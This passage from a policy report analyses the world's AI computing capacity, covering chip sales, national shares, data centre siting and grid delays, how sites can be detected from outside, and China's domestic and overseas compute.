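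The same caution applies to other countries with large announcements. The planned list includes about 5 million H100-equivalents for the South Korean site, 1.3 million for a campus in France and 1.1 million for one in India. Each would be larger than Colossus 2 is today. But Epoch AI projects that the two largest sites at the start of 2028 will be in the United States. Meta's Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would each have more than 3 million H100-equivalents, and Stargate UAE would be about level with Google's Goodnight site for third place.

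### How fast the total grows, and who gets the new chips

The computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. The older, often repeated figure of a doubling every seven months is for the total stock since 2022, so it includes that surge.

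Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia was between two generations of chips and had recorded no sales of the newer one, Rubin, by July 2026. Other suppliers were still accelerating. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about a tenth of the world's total at the end of 2025.

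At such rates, most of the world's capacity is always less than a year old. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, capacity sold more than a year ago makes up 1/2.5, or 40%, of all capacity sold to date, and the past year's sales make up the other 60%. National shares can therefore change quickly. A country that has no AI chips today and receives 5% of the next year's sales would have 3% of the world's total by the end of that year. Export decisions can also have large effects within a year or two, because a country that stops receiving chips keeps its old ones but soon has a much smaller share.

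So far the new chips have made computing more concentrated. The United States reportedly received 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022. If that continued, its share of the total would reach about 76% within a year. The five largest American owners raised their share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies' share has fallen. China's capacity has grown, but more slowly than the world's.

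The number of AI agents that all these chips could run has probably grown faster than their total computing capacity. Epoch AI now measures inference capacity with an index that covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by arithmetic alone grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI has not published national shares by this index. They could differ from the shares in H100-equivalents, especially for China, where many chips have low rated speeds.

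AI computing is spread across many sites, even within the United States. The largest site at the end of 2025, New Carlisle, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, a little over 2% of the world's total. Stopping most of the world's AI instances by cutting off power would require action at dozens of large sites and a great many small ones. Most of those sites, however, are in the United States, and a few companies own most of the chips in them.

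## Why are the largest sites where they are, and could they be built elsewhere?

The largest AI sites are mostly in places where developers could get hundreds of megawatts of electricity quickly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, companies are planning gigawatt sites in states like Texas because natural gas is abundant there and regulation is lighter. In some other places, a new data centre can wait up to ten years for a grid connection. These waits limit where companies can build large sites and how quickly they could replace them abroad.

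### What a gigawatt site needs from the grid

A site's total power, or facility power, is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A site with one gigawatt of facility power therefore has about 770 megawatts for its computers, slightly less than Stargate Abilene has now. A one-gigawatt site draws as much electricity as a million American homes, or as much as a typical nuclear power plant produces.

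Power plants have to generate that electricity, and high-voltage lines have to carry it to the site. A substation there connects the site to the lines, and large transformers lower the voltage to a level the equipment can use. The developer also needs a connection agreement, a contract with the grid operator that sets how much power the site may draw and on what terms.

To get a grid connection, the developer applies with a location, a maximum load and a start date. The grid operator then studies whether the grid can supply the load securely and what upgrades that would require. If the developer accepts the terms, the grid company builds the upgrades and switches on the connection. Operators have to do similar studies for new power plants, so long queues form. In Texas, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026), connection requests from large users rose from 63 gigawatts in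 December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's electricity demand has never exceeded 85 gigawatts.

Many of these projects will never be built, because developers file speculative requests or apply for the same project in several places. Two-thirds of requests disappear when developers have to pay, according to industry insiders cited in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Texas now plans to study applications of 75 megawatts or more in batches. The law firm Linklaters (2026) expected the first batch to start in summer 2026 and the next to open for applications a year later, so a developer who misses one batch may be delayed by a year.

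Equipment is also slow to arrive. Manufacturers make large transformers to order, and estimates of the wait vary. Power Magazine reported an average of 128 weeks from a survey in mid-2025, and pv magazine (2026) reported up to four years for high-capacity units. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter waits, over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 for the largest. A developer can order a transformer while the grid operator is still studying the application, so these waits partly overlap. New high-voltage lines are harder to speed up. The United States built an average of 700 miles of them a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year from 2012 to 2016.

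### Ways around the queue

**On-site gas turbines** are the most common way to start early. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee, for example, has about 460 megawatts of them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues measured the time from the start of construction to first operation at 20 American sites in Epoch AI's data. Sites that relied mainly on their own power took 13 months on average, and sites that relied mainly on the grid took 25. The researchers used 18 and 30 months in their own estimates because they expected future projects to be slower.

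Turbines are now scarce too. Orders rose 70% in 2025, large units take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, is sold out through 2028. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts this spare capacity at 30 to 70%, so a one-gigawatt site would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators. Only about a fifth of planned on-site gas projects in the United States have begun clearing land or building. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster for data centres at scale. Most operators want to move to the grid eventually because grid power is cheaper.

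**Batteries** can absorb swings in an AI data centre's load, which can exceed half of the site's rated capacity within a second. They can also power the site for short periods when the grid is under strain.

**Power-plant deals** let a developer build next to an existing power plant or pay for a new one. Google is building a group of data centres in Minnesota with 1.9 gigawatts of wind, solar and battery storage. In June 2026 FERC, the US federal energy regulator, ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large electricity users or propose new ones. The orders cover data centres next to power plants and new services for users with flexible demand.

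**Promising to cut demand at peak hours** may be the cheapest method. Operators size a grid for its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity most of the time. The IEA has estimated that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if these could draw less power from the grid 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. During those hours, a company could use batteries, postpone work or send it to data centres in other regions.

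### What a year's delay costs

To estimate how much these delays matter, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the costs and revenues of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries over 12 years, plus the estimated value of the business at the end. They assumed Nvidia's GB200 chips, an initial rental price of $10 per chip-hour, 70% use and new chips every four years. They discounted future income by about 6% a year. For each country, they averaged the results for a site that waits for the grid and one that starts on its own gas generators.

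In the United States, such a data centre would be worth roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose under various changes.

| Change | Loss ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | 172 |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 |

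Electricity prices have a limited effect on where sites are built, because electricity costs under 5% of revenue in the model's American case. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80% of the initial investment and cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour saves little. Building quickly is worth more than these savings, since a 100-megawatt site can earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity.

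However, the ranking of these factors depends on how much each one changes. British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American electricity. In the model, each 100% increase over the American price adds about $441 million, so paying the British price would add about $880 million, as much as a delay of a year and a half. Electricity price is therefore a serious obstacle in Britain, even if it is secondary in Texas.

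The country ranking largely follows the time from approval to first operation. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, at about 22 months, and the United States second, at 24. Finland, Canada and India come next. Britain takes an estimated 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany, which ranks last, 42. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth. The researchers have moderate to high confidence in the American timeline and less in the others, some of which rely heavily on two or three projects.

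The differences in value are fairly small. A data centre in the UAE is worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, while a 5% rise in revenue would add 8.5% to a data centre's value. In a scenario with a long war in the Gulf, the UAE falls to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States. Four other countries rank between them, so a company that could not build in the United States would have at least four alternatives where a data centre would be worth less than 7.8% below the US value. But the model assumes that revenue is the same everywhere and that a developer can get 100 megawatts. Finding a gigawatt is harder. Epoch AI calculates that 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would take about 90% of Britain's generating capacity and 50% of France's, so each one-gigawatt site would take about 3% in Britain and nearly 2% in France.

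### Five places compared

| Place | Time to power | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 months; grid queue of 1 to 3 years, but up to 7 in Northern Virginia | Grid upgrades, turbines, local opposition |
| Ireland | 7.5 to 18 months for a connection offer, before construction | Developers must supply matching generation |
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months, before any delay from war | Security, insurance, shipping |
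| India | 39 months with a grid connection | Transmission lines and land |
| Malaysia | Grid queue of under 3 years | Few public figures |

American timelines vary widely by state. Texas connects new power plants before finishing all the grid upgrades and limits their output when lines are full. Connecting a plant there takes two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American timelines would look more like Germany's without on-site power.

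Ireland attracted so many data centres that their share of national electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to CRU, the Irish utility regulator. In November 2021, the regulator introduced rules that amounted to a de facto moratorium on new connections, in the view of the law firm William Fry. A new policy of December 2025 allows connections again, under conditions set out in *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) from EirGrid, the company that runs the Irish grid. A data centre of 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts) or more must have new generation or storage nearby that can cover its full load. Within six years of opening, it must also get at least 80% of its electricity from new Irish renewable projects. If its generator fails and the owner has no credible plan to replace it, the data centre can lose its connection. A pending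 court challenge could still change the policy.

A one-gigawatt site running at full load all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity, nearly as much as the 9.4 terawatt-hours that EirGrid forecast for all Irish data centres in 2025.

In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to give AI sites priority. Epoch AI expects the first 1.4 gigawatts of Stargate UAE to be complete by January 2028, about two and a half years after construction began. But Iran's military has publicly threatened the site, and the war that began in 2026 disrupted the ports that handle imported building materials. By one estimate, insurance against war damage in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. A short war would put the UAE slightly behind the United States in the Carnegie ranking.

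India has low construction costs and is offering foreign companies a 20-year tax holiday. Phillips-Robins and colleagues left the tax holiday out of their main estimate because the government had not yet implemented it. In an optimistic case, it could lift India above the United States. But transmission lines between Indian states typically take 30 to 36 months to build, not counting delays from land disputes. Colt, a data centre company, opened its 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

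Malaysia is not in the Carnegie model. Its queue of under three years is shorter than Germany's or Britain's. The rapid growth of the Nusajaya site shows that power was available for at least one very large site there, but not how much more the local grid could support.

### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that 77% of voters overall opposed the data centres. Some measures banned construction, others stopped planned projects, and more than half began as citizens' initiatives. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people he canvassed kept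 bringing up utility bills and data centres. Opponents also object to water use and air pollution.

Ten towns and villages in Ohio voted to change their charters to keep out very large data centres, several by more than 70%, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Some were responding to a particular project and others to what had happened in neighbouring towns.

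When a town bans construction, developers mostly move to the next town. State governments could do more to slow construction, and Ruddock notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause. During the campaign, the incoming governor of Texas urged her predecessor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Texas has the most large sites, and a statewide pause there could cause the kind of one-year delay that puts the United States fifth in the Carnegie ranking. Developers could still turn to other states before going abroad.

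### How long would a lost gigawatt take to replace?

If the owner of a one-gigawatt site in the United States had to replace it abroad, with nothing already under construction there, American construction times suggest how long the building work might take. Among the American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, reaching one gigawatt took, or was expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's database has no operating site of this size outside the United States, so estimates for other countries have to rely on plans and smaller projects.

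The Carnegie timelines run from approval to first operation, so they leave out the time needed for planning and permits and for filling the site with working computers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow a year to fill 100 megawatts. A 1,000-megawatt site might take one to two years, since crews can work on several buildings at once. Planning might take roughly 7.5 to 18 months, the time needed to get a connection offer in Ireland.

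| Destination | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, with land and power arranged | Stargate UAE's schedule | About 2.5 years |
| Country with average delays | 0.6–1.5 years of planning, 2–3 to first operation, 1–2 to fill | About 4 to 6 years |
| Germany | 0.6–1.5 years of planning, 3.5 to first operation, 1–2 to fill | About 5 to 7 years |

Individual projects can take longer. A 720-megawatt data centre in Northumberland, in northern England, is due to open in 2030 but won't be complete until 2036.

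The owner could ship the old chips to the new site if both governments allowed it. Servers and networking equipment, which can be moved, account for about two-thirds of the roughly $30 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site. But if chips have a useful life of four years, as the Carnegie model assumes, two and a half years in a warehouse would use up more than half of it. An owner in a hurry would do better to put the chips in existing data centres with spare power, or to have a second site ready in advance.

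### What would show from outside

Outsiders would probably notice a replacement site long before it opened. Epoch AI uses free, low-resolution satellite images, available about every three days, to see when a developer clears land and puts up buildings. Sharper commercial images show rows of cooling units, backup generators and the substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI normally estimates that crews need another 150 days after the roof is on to install and connect the equipment, so even someone who first noticed the site at that stage would have several months' warning.

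The cooling units also indicate a site's approximate size, because almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove. Its estimates were between 77% and 118% of other available figures, such as those based on the number of chips. Permits for diesel generators or gas turbines often state their capacity, and thermal images from drones can show whether a building is running.

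This works less well in some places. Many governments don't publish permits online, and substations in China are often inside buildings. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's coverage of the world's AI computing had risen only slightly since September, to 46% (range 30 to 79%). Even when a site is well documented, it may be hard to tell who is using it, because contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret.

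The host government has better information than a foreign observer. Its grid operator has the developer's application, and the electricity supplier can read the meter. A site with its own gas turbines could avoid the meter, but it would need a large fuel supply and would give off heat and exhaust. So a gigawatt site could hardly operate without the host government knowing, though a friendly government might help hide the site's purpose from others.

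### What a site of 1 to 50 megawatts needs

Small sites are much easier to place, and they can still run many copies of an AI model. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so one megawatt of IT power can run about 100 servers. If each copy of a trillion-weight model needs two servers, one megawatt can run about 50 copies, and 50 megawatts can run about 2,500.

Rules for large users often don't apply to sites of this size. FERC's orders of June 2026 apply to users of more than 50 megawatts that connect to high-voltage lines (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*), and the Texas batches start at 75 megawatts. Ireland is stricter. A data centre of 1 to 10 megavolt-amperes there must still have enough generation for its full load, but doesn't have to give the generator its own grid connection. Only sites below 1 megavolt-ampere are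 exempt from the process, and EirGrid must still consider whether the local grid has room for them. Developers also can't split a large project to qualify as smaller ones.

The equipment is also easier to get. Supplies of the smaller transformers that local networks use have improved, and small gas turbines arrive sooner than large ones. Construction can still be slow, and in India, older and mostly smaller data centres generally took two to three years to build.

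The quickest option is to rent space in an existing building that has enough spare power and cooling. Cooling may be harder to find than power. By 2027, a rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could at its peak draw as much power as 65 households, and a building designed for ordinary servers may need expensive changes to remove that much heat. Older accelerators are easier to accommodate. H100 servers, for example, can run on air cooling.

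Smaller sites are also harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, and that together they could hold a significant amount of AI computing. But matching a one-gigawatt site would take 20 sites of 50 megawatts or 1,000 of one megawatt. Most would depend on a landlord or an electricity supplier that the local government could order to shut them down.

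## How does China arrange its computing at home and abroad?

China has plenty of electricity for AI but too few advanced chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead of the G7 countries and their partners in energy, level with them in AI models and well behind in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. China launched its main computing programme, "East Data, West Compute", in 2022 to use this electricity. The chip shortage has since become the bigger constraint, limiting both what Chinese data centres can do and how many data centres Chinese companies can build abroad.

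### East Data, West Compute

In 2022 about 80% of China's computing was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west, according to ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, chose eight regions as national hubs for data centres. Companies in the east were to send data to western sites with cheap land, cool air and plentiful wind and solar power. The planners hoped this would bring investment and skilled workers to poorer provinces.

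Four of the hubs (Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia) are remote provinces with surplus energy. The other four surround large groups of cities: Beijing and Tianjin, Shanghai and the Yangtze Delta, Guangdong and Hong Kong, and Chengdu and Chongqing. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the hubs held more than 80% of the country's AI computing in March 2026. That doesn't show a move west, because the figure includes data centres near cities like Shanghai. ChinaTalk cites a 2025 ranking of provinces by a state research institute, which put Hebei, the province around Beijing, first, the coastal provinces of Guangdong and Jiangsu second and third, Guizhou fourth and Inner Mongolia fifth.

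ChinaTalk concludes that most new capacity has gone to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. This fits the ranking but understates the growth in Inner Mongolia. Ulanqab, a city there, is only 350 kilometres from Beijing, and a signal between them takes about four milliseconds. Electricity in Ulanqab costs 0.30 to 0.35 yuan (about five US cents) per kilowatt-hour. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud division opened its first project in Ulanqab in 2020, ran out of capacity in late 2023 and now operates nearly half of the city's data centres. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin that training was moving west for cheap energy while inference moved east to be near users. He said that clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips now go to places like Ulanqab, whereas the small early ones stayed near the coast.

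Satellite evidence supports part of this account. Of the largest Chinese AI sites that Epoch AI has examined, some are in Inner Mongolia and the rest are inland of Beijing and Shanghai.

| Site | Hub | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangbei | Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Alibaba | About 130,000 (June estimate) |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia | Possibly ByteDance | 123,000 |
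| Huawei Horinger | Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 |
| Huawei Wuhu | Yangtze Delta | Huawei | Probably similar to Horinger or slightly more |

The Ulanqab site belongs to VNET, a Chinese data centre company. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) projects that it will reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, which would make it larger than any Chinese site today. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Envision Group finished another facility in the city, which the company calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility, though a finished building may not have its chips yet.

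Electricity use gives a better idea of the scale. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and is expected to use 9 billion in 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). The 2026 figure averages about one gigawatt across all the city's computing, less than Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana could draw by itself.

### Empty racks and sold-out chips

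Many of the western data centres are underused. ChinaTalk, citing the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes one that a western city built more than 20 kilometres outside town for the cool weather and cheap land. Fewer than half of its racks held servers, those servers were busy less than 30% of the time, and the site cost more than 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to run. China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation in late 2024, and almost 400 more under construction or planned. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* attributes the underuse to competition between local governments and speculative building. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) points out that the central government also encouraged local governments to build somewhat ahead of demand.

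Yet by August 2026 Huawei's Ascend 910C chip was sold out in China, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Timing partly explains how the country can have both idle data centres and too few chips, because the best-documented cases of idle capacity are from 2024 and early 2025. Another reason is that many sites in western China contain ordinary servers for storage and general computing, which are little use for large AI models. A rack can also be empty because its owner can't get accelerators.

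A Chinese industry newspaper cited by ChinaTalk also lists a shortage of skilled staff and delays in sending data over long distances. The staff shortage is plausible, since a 2021 survey found that 87.5% of data centre workers were in the north, east and south of the country. Distance should matter less, since fibre delays within China are too short for a chatbot user to notice.

The government's remedy is to connect the data centres and sell their spare capacity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated an official plan that called for direct network links between the hubs' clusters by 2025. By March 2026 a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million petaflops of capacity, out of the 1.88 million that CGTN gives as the national total for AI. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.) Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning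 network to sell surplus data center compute power* notes that some sites run Nvidia's CUDA software and others Huawei's equivalent, CANN, so a program written for one can't run on the other without being adapted. For a government that wants to know what runs on its territory, monitoring the data centres may be more useful than dispatching work to them. The platform covers 73% of China's official AI capacity, whereas Epoch AI can locate only 46% of the world's.

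### The Horinger site

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Inner Mongolia's capital, Hohhot, is the best-studied Chinese AI site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's capacity from commercial satellite images. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because it has so few cooling towers that it probably doesn't hold powerful AI chips. The cooling equipment for the other four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

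Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that 170 megawatts are in operation. Three of the buildings were running by August 2026, and Epoch AI expects the fourth to follow by December. The signs of use were water vapour above a cooling tower in one image and coloured ghosts around the fans in another, which meant that the fans were turning. The estimate also allows for empty racks, since only about 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger area are reportedly in use.

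No outsider has counted the site's chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred the number from Huawei's sales in the months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so eight could just hold a trillion-weight model. If each copy used 16 chips, to leave room for users' text, the site could run about 6,500 copies.

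SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest American site by computing capacity, has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. Its power supply is 5.6 times as large, and it gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt, so extra electricity could make up only part of the difference. If Horinger had chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, it would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents on its present power.

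A shortage of land doesn't seem to be limiting the campus. One unconfirmed report suggests that it could grow to 50 buildings, but only one new building was under construction in August. Epoch AI projects that the campus will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Construction has been slower than the industry claims. Caixin Global gives 6 to 12 months as the usual building time in China and 100 days for a modular data centre in Ulanqab. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, and VNET's first buildings in Ulanqab took about one. Huawei may have had little reason to build faster if it lacked chips to put in the buildings.

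### Why Huawei can't make enough chips

Huawei made an estimated 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its expected output is equivalent to 23 million H100s, compared with 880,000 for Huawei.

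Memory is the main bottleneck. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. A model repeatedly reads its weights to produce text, and if memory is slow, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, dominate HBM production, and the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks by then, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will use up its share of these in 2026.

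| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from stockpiles, with some help from smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the year's chips would use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had to rely on that alone, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei has adapted by using the slower memory in the 950PR, a chip for the first stage of inference, in which the model reads the user's text. That stage needs more arithmetic and less memory traffic than writing the answer. The smuggling estimates are speculative, but even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

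China also has trouble making the processors. Export controls keep out the most advanced chipmaking machines, and many of the chips SMIC makes for Huawei are defective. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why the Ascend 950 has much smaller processor dies than the 910C. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, through a shell company, so even the chips at Horinger may be partly foreign-made.

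Huawei's AI chips are in tight supply. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total 2026 output of that chip. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a one-gigawatt site, but 160,000 chips would need less than 300 megawatts at the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's next building at Horinger. They would provide only about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

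The Chinese state directs buyers towards domestic chips. Tao writes that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity prices by up to half for large data centres that use them. Newer guidelines require any data centre with government support to use only domestic chips, and to replace foreign ones in projects already under way. The discount doesn't fully offset the extra electricity that less efficient chips use. Horinger uses about 2.5 times as much electricity as the American site Colossus 2 for the same computing, so even at half price its power bill would be a quarter higher than if it paid full price and had chips as efficient as Colossus 2's. But electricity is only about 5% of the total cost over three years, by ChinaTalk's estimate for a 400-megawatt site, so developers probably lose more by giving up Nvidia's software and faster chips.

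### Chinese companies' computing abroad

Alibaba and Tencent rent out computing from cloud regions in Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Japan, South Korea and Germany, among other places, and Huawei also has regions in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. In the Oxford team's 2025 census, Chinese companies had at least 17 cloud regions with AI accelerators outside mainland China. These regions serve local businesses and Chinese companies operating abroad. All the chips recorded in such regions in the first census were Nvidia's.

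Little evidence suggests that any of these regions is large. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire found no evidence of any data centre outside China with a large AI cluster that a Chinese company both owned and operated. This is consistent with the census, which counts a region even if it has only a few servers. McGuire attributes the lack of large clusters to Chinese companies being unable to legally buy the best American chips for their own data centres, and to Huawei not making enough chips to supply both China and the rest of the world. American cloud companies were also spending about seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors.

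Huawei made its first major overseas pitch for AI data centres at a trade fair in Barcelona in March 2026, promising to deliver a complete one in four to six months (*Huawei's Flatpack AI Datacentres Go Global*, 2026). By September it had shelved the international launch because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026). A foreign data centre with Huawei's Ascend chips and a Chinese operator would have been largely independent of American suppliers, but for now the company has few chips to spare.

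Chinese companies get most of their foreign computing by renting it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used a simulation to combine reports on individual projects, and estimated that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate includes a multiplier for undiscovered sites, so it is closer to an informed guess than a count. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that involves Oracle and is for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance also works with Nvidia through a company called Aolani Cloud, and Alibaba and Tencent have projects across Southeast Asia. Many of these sites have newer Nvidia chips than Chinese companies can legally buy at home.

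The delay between China and the foreign sites seems unlikely to make this computing much less useful for large-scale training, because only the chips need fast links to one another, and engineers can supervise them from another continent. ChinaTalk doubts that the computing is much use for such training because of the delay, but Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

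### Is there a second network?

ChinaTalk estimates that China contains about 1.8 million H100-equivalents: 904,000 from domestic chips, 460,000 from legal imports and 452,000 from smuggling. The official total of 1.88 million petaflops equals about 1.9 million H100-equivalents if it was measured in 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 delivers about one petaflop. This agreement gives some support to the estimate but may be partly luck. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* equated 24,000 petaflops at a data centre in Xinjiang with 12,000 H100s, or two petaflops each. At that rate, the official total would equal only about 940,000 H100s.

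The Chinese state controls both the territory where this domestic capacity is located and its operators. Chinese designers supply the chips for about half of the capacity, and the United States has little power over the American chips in the other half now that they are in China.

China has less control over the computing its companies use abroad. When ByteDance rents chips in Johor, China can give orders to ByteDance, but it can't keep the site running if Malaysia or the operator's government wants it closed. More than a third of the computing that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese companies is rented abroad in this way. Beijing has more control over Chinese companies' own cloud regions abroad, but these appear to be small. China therefore has a large national network and a modest amount of its own capacity abroad, and its companies rent much of the rest from its rivals' suppliers.

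### Closing the gap or falling behind?

The case that China is catching up rests mostly on progress in hardware. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 and three times as fast in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "very, very close". A Huawei executive quoted in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* went further, saying that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Both men had a commercial interest in making these claims, since Huawei wants customers and Nvidia wanted permission to export to China.

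Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips with fast optical connections, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a system with 8,192 is due at the end of 2026. Software has been a bigger problem. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In a sign of improvement, the delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

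The official totals also suggest rapid growth. They rose 2.4-fold in nine months, from 788,000 petaflops in June 2025 to 1.88 million in March 2026, while the world's capacity roughly doubled. But the increase exceeds Huawei's entire expected output for 2026. Other suppliers and smuggling can account for some of it, and officials may also have started counting more existing equipment.

McGuire and Epoch AI argue that China is falling further behind, and their production figures are hard to dismiss. McGuire calculated that even under generous assumptions, Huawei's computing output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's by next year, up from about seven times now and three times in 2025. Part of the increase since 2025 comes from a switch to 4-bit arithmetic, which newer Nvidia chips do especially well.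 Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for many inference jobs, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, which means China is catching up on this measure, though from very far behind.

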